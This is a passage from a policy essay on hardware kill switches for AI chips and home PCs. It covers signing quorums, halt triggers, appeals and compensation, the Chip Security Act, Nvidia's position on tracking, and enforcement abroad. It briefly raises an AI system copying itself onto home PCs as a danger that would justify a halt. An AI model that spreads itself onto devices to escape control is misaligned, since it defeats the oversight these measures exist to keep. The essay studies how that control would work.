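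If devices need signatures to run, holders can disable them by refusing to sign, so owners are safer with a low *k*. Under a 2-of-5 rule, four holders would have to refuse before devices stopped, but two dishonest holders could undermine a halt by issuing licences. If devices need signatures to stop, owners are safer with a high *k*. Under a 4-of-5 rule, four holders would have to agree before anyone could disable a device, but two could block a halt by refusing to sign.

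Abuse is also easier to prove with a stop command than with a missing licence, because the command carries the signatures of those who approved it, while a licence might be missing because of malice, a power cut or a lost key.

Five institutions could sign a weekly certificate that lets automated servers issue licences until it expires, since they could not consider every daily renewal separately. To begin a halt, the institutions would decline to sign the next certificate, or cancel the current one if they could not wait. Someone who stole a server's key could use it only until that week's certificate expired.

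Plan A divides control between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI chips would go to data centres that both countries could audit, and the two governments would raise the ceiling on AI capabilities together. Either could therefore block an increase. If the chips also needed signatures from both governments to run (a 2-of-2 rule), either government could halt them alone. This rule suits data centres because each government mainly fears that the other will race ahead.

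The same rule would be dangerous for home devices, since either government could disable the other country's PCs and phones during an unrelated dispute. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START, the US-Russia nuclear arms treaty, was suspended in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026. If a chip agreement broke down in the same way and one side stopped signing, ordinary people in both countries would lose the use of their computers.

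Requiring both governments to sign a stop command would avoid this, but either could then block a halt. Each government could instead hold the keys for devices in its own territory, but it would then have to trust the other not to exempt secret projects. Plan A is meant to solve that lack of trust.

### Rules for a consumer halt

Shared signing limits who can use the switch, but a law would still have to specify when they may use it and what they owe the owners.

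The trigger should name a specific danger, because different dangers call for different responses. Evidence of a large pooled training run might justify closing the servers that coordinate it, while an AI system copying itself onto home PCs might justify stopping the PCs. A general finding that AI had become too dangerous could justify almost anything. The body that judges the evidence should not hold a key, so that no institution can both declare an emergency and act on it. The trigger may be the hardest rule to write, since Barnett warns that no reliable test shows when a model has become catastrophically dangerous.

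A time limit works best if it is part of the stop command. Each command could carry an expiry date, after which devices would start working again unless the holders signed a new one. The devices would need clocks that their owners could not set forward. Automatic expiry doesn't work with licences, because a device without a licence stays off until someone issues one, whatever the law says about deadlines. Under MIRI's draft treaty, emergency changes to compute limits expire after 30 days, but a halt that disabled PCs would need to expire after a few days unless extended. Extensions should require a vote, because officials tend to renew emergency powers routinely. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979.

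Some devices would have to keep working, such as those in hospitals, power stations and emergency call centres. But an exempt PC can run a dangerous model as well as any other. If 2% of the world's 300 million AI-capable PCs were exempt, 6 million would stay on, and all of them would be worth stealing or hacking. The law should therefore exempt functions instead of whole devices where possible. A hospital PC could still show a patient's records with both memory and arithmetic limited to the 1% fallback speed described earlier.

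Advance notice would give people time to take their devices offline, so most notice would have to come as the halt began. Police already delay notice for this reason when they remove malware under a court warrant. Each device could display the reason for the halt, its expiry date and a way to appeal. Devices could also reject any stop command that didn't appear in a public log, so that a government couldn't secretly disable one journalist's computer. Web browsers already do a similar check, confirming that the certificates identifying websites are in public logs.

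Appeals would have to be fast. If a halt stopped the 70 million AI-capable PCs in the United States and one owner in a thousand appealed, there would be 70,000 cases. At an hour each, deciding them within three working days would take about 2,900 officials. Owners with urgent cases could get a temporary unlock while they waited. But even one day is long enough to fine-tune a model on a gaming card, so officials would have to limit these unlocks to people with a documented need.

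Owners might get no compensation unless the law provided it. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, but courts have made exceptions in emergencies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed oil companies nothing for terminals in Manila that the US Army had destroyed to keep them from Japanese forces. Paying $5 a day for each of 70 million PCs would cost $350 million a day, or $10.5 billion over 30 days. The government could afford that in a real emergency, and the expense would give it a reason to keep a halt short.

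The law should also require an independent review of every use of the switch, including false alarms. A court could confirm or cancel a shutdown order within days, before the order could be extended. A separate body with access to the secret evidence could later publish a fuller account. That body should also review drills and failed attempts, because a switch that nobody tests may not work when governments need it.

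### A switch held by the owner

California's 2014 smartphone law gives control of the switch to the phone's owner. Since July 2015, new smartphones sold in the state have had to include a way to lock a stolen phone remotely. The phone prompts its owner to turn the feature on during setup, and the owner can turn it off at any time. The lock must be reversible, survive a factory reset and leave emergency calls working. A government agency generally needs a court order before using the lock to interrupt service, under rules California adopted after the BART shutdown.

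Owners have a reason to support the law's switch because it protects them from thieves. Officials reported that iPhone thefts in San Francisco fell by 40% in the year after Apple introduced its own lock in 2013. A government halt would often go against owners' wishes, so some would try to defeat it. An owner-held switch might still help during a halt if owners also wanted their machines stopped, for instance because malware had taken over their PCs for a training run, but it would not stop someone who meant to misuse a model.

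### American chip rules in December 2026

The American chip rules under debate in late 2026 deal with exports and smuggling, and none would create a switch for home devices. The Chip Security Act would require companies to show that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in countries such as China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

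The Act very probably leaves out consumer cards. The original version, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined covered chips by export-control category. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the proposed language reached some high-end gaming cards. But the June 2026 text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), excludes CPUs and any chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. Eastland's sources say negotiators made only minimal changes to the Act before leaders approved it.

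The June text also says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, require physical changes to chips for tracking, or apply the rules to chips inside the United States. This does not ban kill switches. Huizenga's text has the Secretary study ways to prevent unauthorised use of the chips, and allows stronger security requirements later.

The requirements would also take effect slowly. Companies would have a year from the Act's passage to put basic measures in place. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the 2025 version allowed only 180 days for these, and calculates that stronger measures might take about four years. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, adds that inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler might have time to move chips before inspectors arrived. The Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record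 of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman thinks these records could help verify a future treaty, but they would not cover gaming cards.

A company could meet the requirements through inspections, signed statements or location checks. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes software that estimates a chip's position from how long messages take to travel between it and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, which rules out China. A chip cannot seem closer than it is, because delaying its reply only makes it seem farther away.

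In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The government had previously presumed it would refuse such sales. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the main conditions: enough supply left for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, checks on customers and safeguards on remote access. The government still presumes it will refuse requests to transfer the chips between buyers within China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

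These conditions govern who may buy a chip but give nobody the power to shut it down after the sale. They have had little effect so far. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers but none had shipped, and that Nvidia later halted H200 shipments.

American politicians have shown little interest in consumer hardware. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored a separate bill that would require export licences for AI chips. In Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), he says that if the chips were only for Xbox games, he would have "absolutely no business" interfering with their sale. A government that wanted to include gaming cards in a halt would need a new law and a different political argument.

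### Nvidia, China and hidden controls

The dispute over kill switches began with data-centre chips. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chip might contain hidden tracking features. China's cybersecurity regulator has also asked whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this.

In August 2025 Nvidia said publicly, in English and Chinese, that its chips contain no kill switches, backdoors or spyware. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued that a single built-in point of control is always a bad idea because hackers could exploit it, and that security features should depend on the user's consent. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since it was trying to resume sales in China.

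Reber also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. The government planned to keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two federal agencies, so that police with legal authority could decrypt calls. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking police access. The flaw weakened the government's control but did not expose users to hackers, so it supports only part of Reber's argument. It still shows that splitting keys between institutions cannot make up for a flaw in the device.

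Petrie's scattered circuits and quorum of signers partly address the objection about a single point of failure, but they don't address consent. Reber's argument is therefore stronger for home devices than for data centres, whose owners could accept the control as a condition of buying the chips.

Nvidia has since become more willing to support tracking. In March 2026, an industry group it belongs to called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has nothing in writing.

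On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it can monitor chips but cannot disable them. Nvidia has changed its position on tracking, but the change does not include an off switch.

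### Devices and governments abroad

The United States could impose a switch on many devices used in other countries. American companies design nearly all PC processors and graphics chips, and could build in a licence requirement before export. They also sign the firmware and drivers that these devices install later. Phones are harder to cover because MediaTek in Taiwan and Huawei and Unisoc in China also design phone processors.

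Foreign governments would have good reason to refuse an American switch. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American policy is so unpredictable that even friendly countries should be wary of depending on AI technology they do not control. A switch in their citizens' phones and PCs would make them much more dependent. Giving foreign regulators some of the keys might help, but only if the United States could not reach the quorum without them.

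Buyers could also turn to chips without a switch. The June text of the Chip Security Act addresses this problem for data-centre chips by allowing the Commerce Secretary to waive the requirements if they burden American companies too much and enough foreign chips fall outside the rules. Smuggling would add to the problem, since a gaming card is much easier to smuggle than a server. Chatham House says chip smuggling is reportedly widespread and grey markets in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore have allegedly supplied China.

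MIRI argues that a halt on large-scale AI development could work even if some countries did not join. Members would refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing. If a project was moving towards superintelligence, members would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

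That strategy would work much less well for consumer devices. Countries outside the agreement already have millions of PCs, and refusing to sell them new ones would hurt schools, hospitals and businesses. If those countries held a tenth of the world's 300 million AI-capable PCs, 30 million would be out of reach, twice the number that might be enough for a frontier training run. A coalition could sabotage a data centre, but it could hardly sabotage the PCs in homes across a country. Someone could also use an uncovered PC to launch a cyberattack on a country that had joined.

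Countries that make their own chips can avoid the switch. Chatham House points out that American export controls did not prevent Huawei from releasing its Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023. China can also supply other countries, so a consumer halt would need China's agreement and probably a separate set of keys that China controls. The rest of the coalition would then depend on China to use those keys.

MIRI's draft also requires countries that leave to help neutralise their large chip clusters over 12 months. A government could not easily do the same with its citizens' PCs. If those PCs needed licences from the coalition to run, the coalition could disable them when the country left, but citizens would lose the use of their PCs because of their government's decision.
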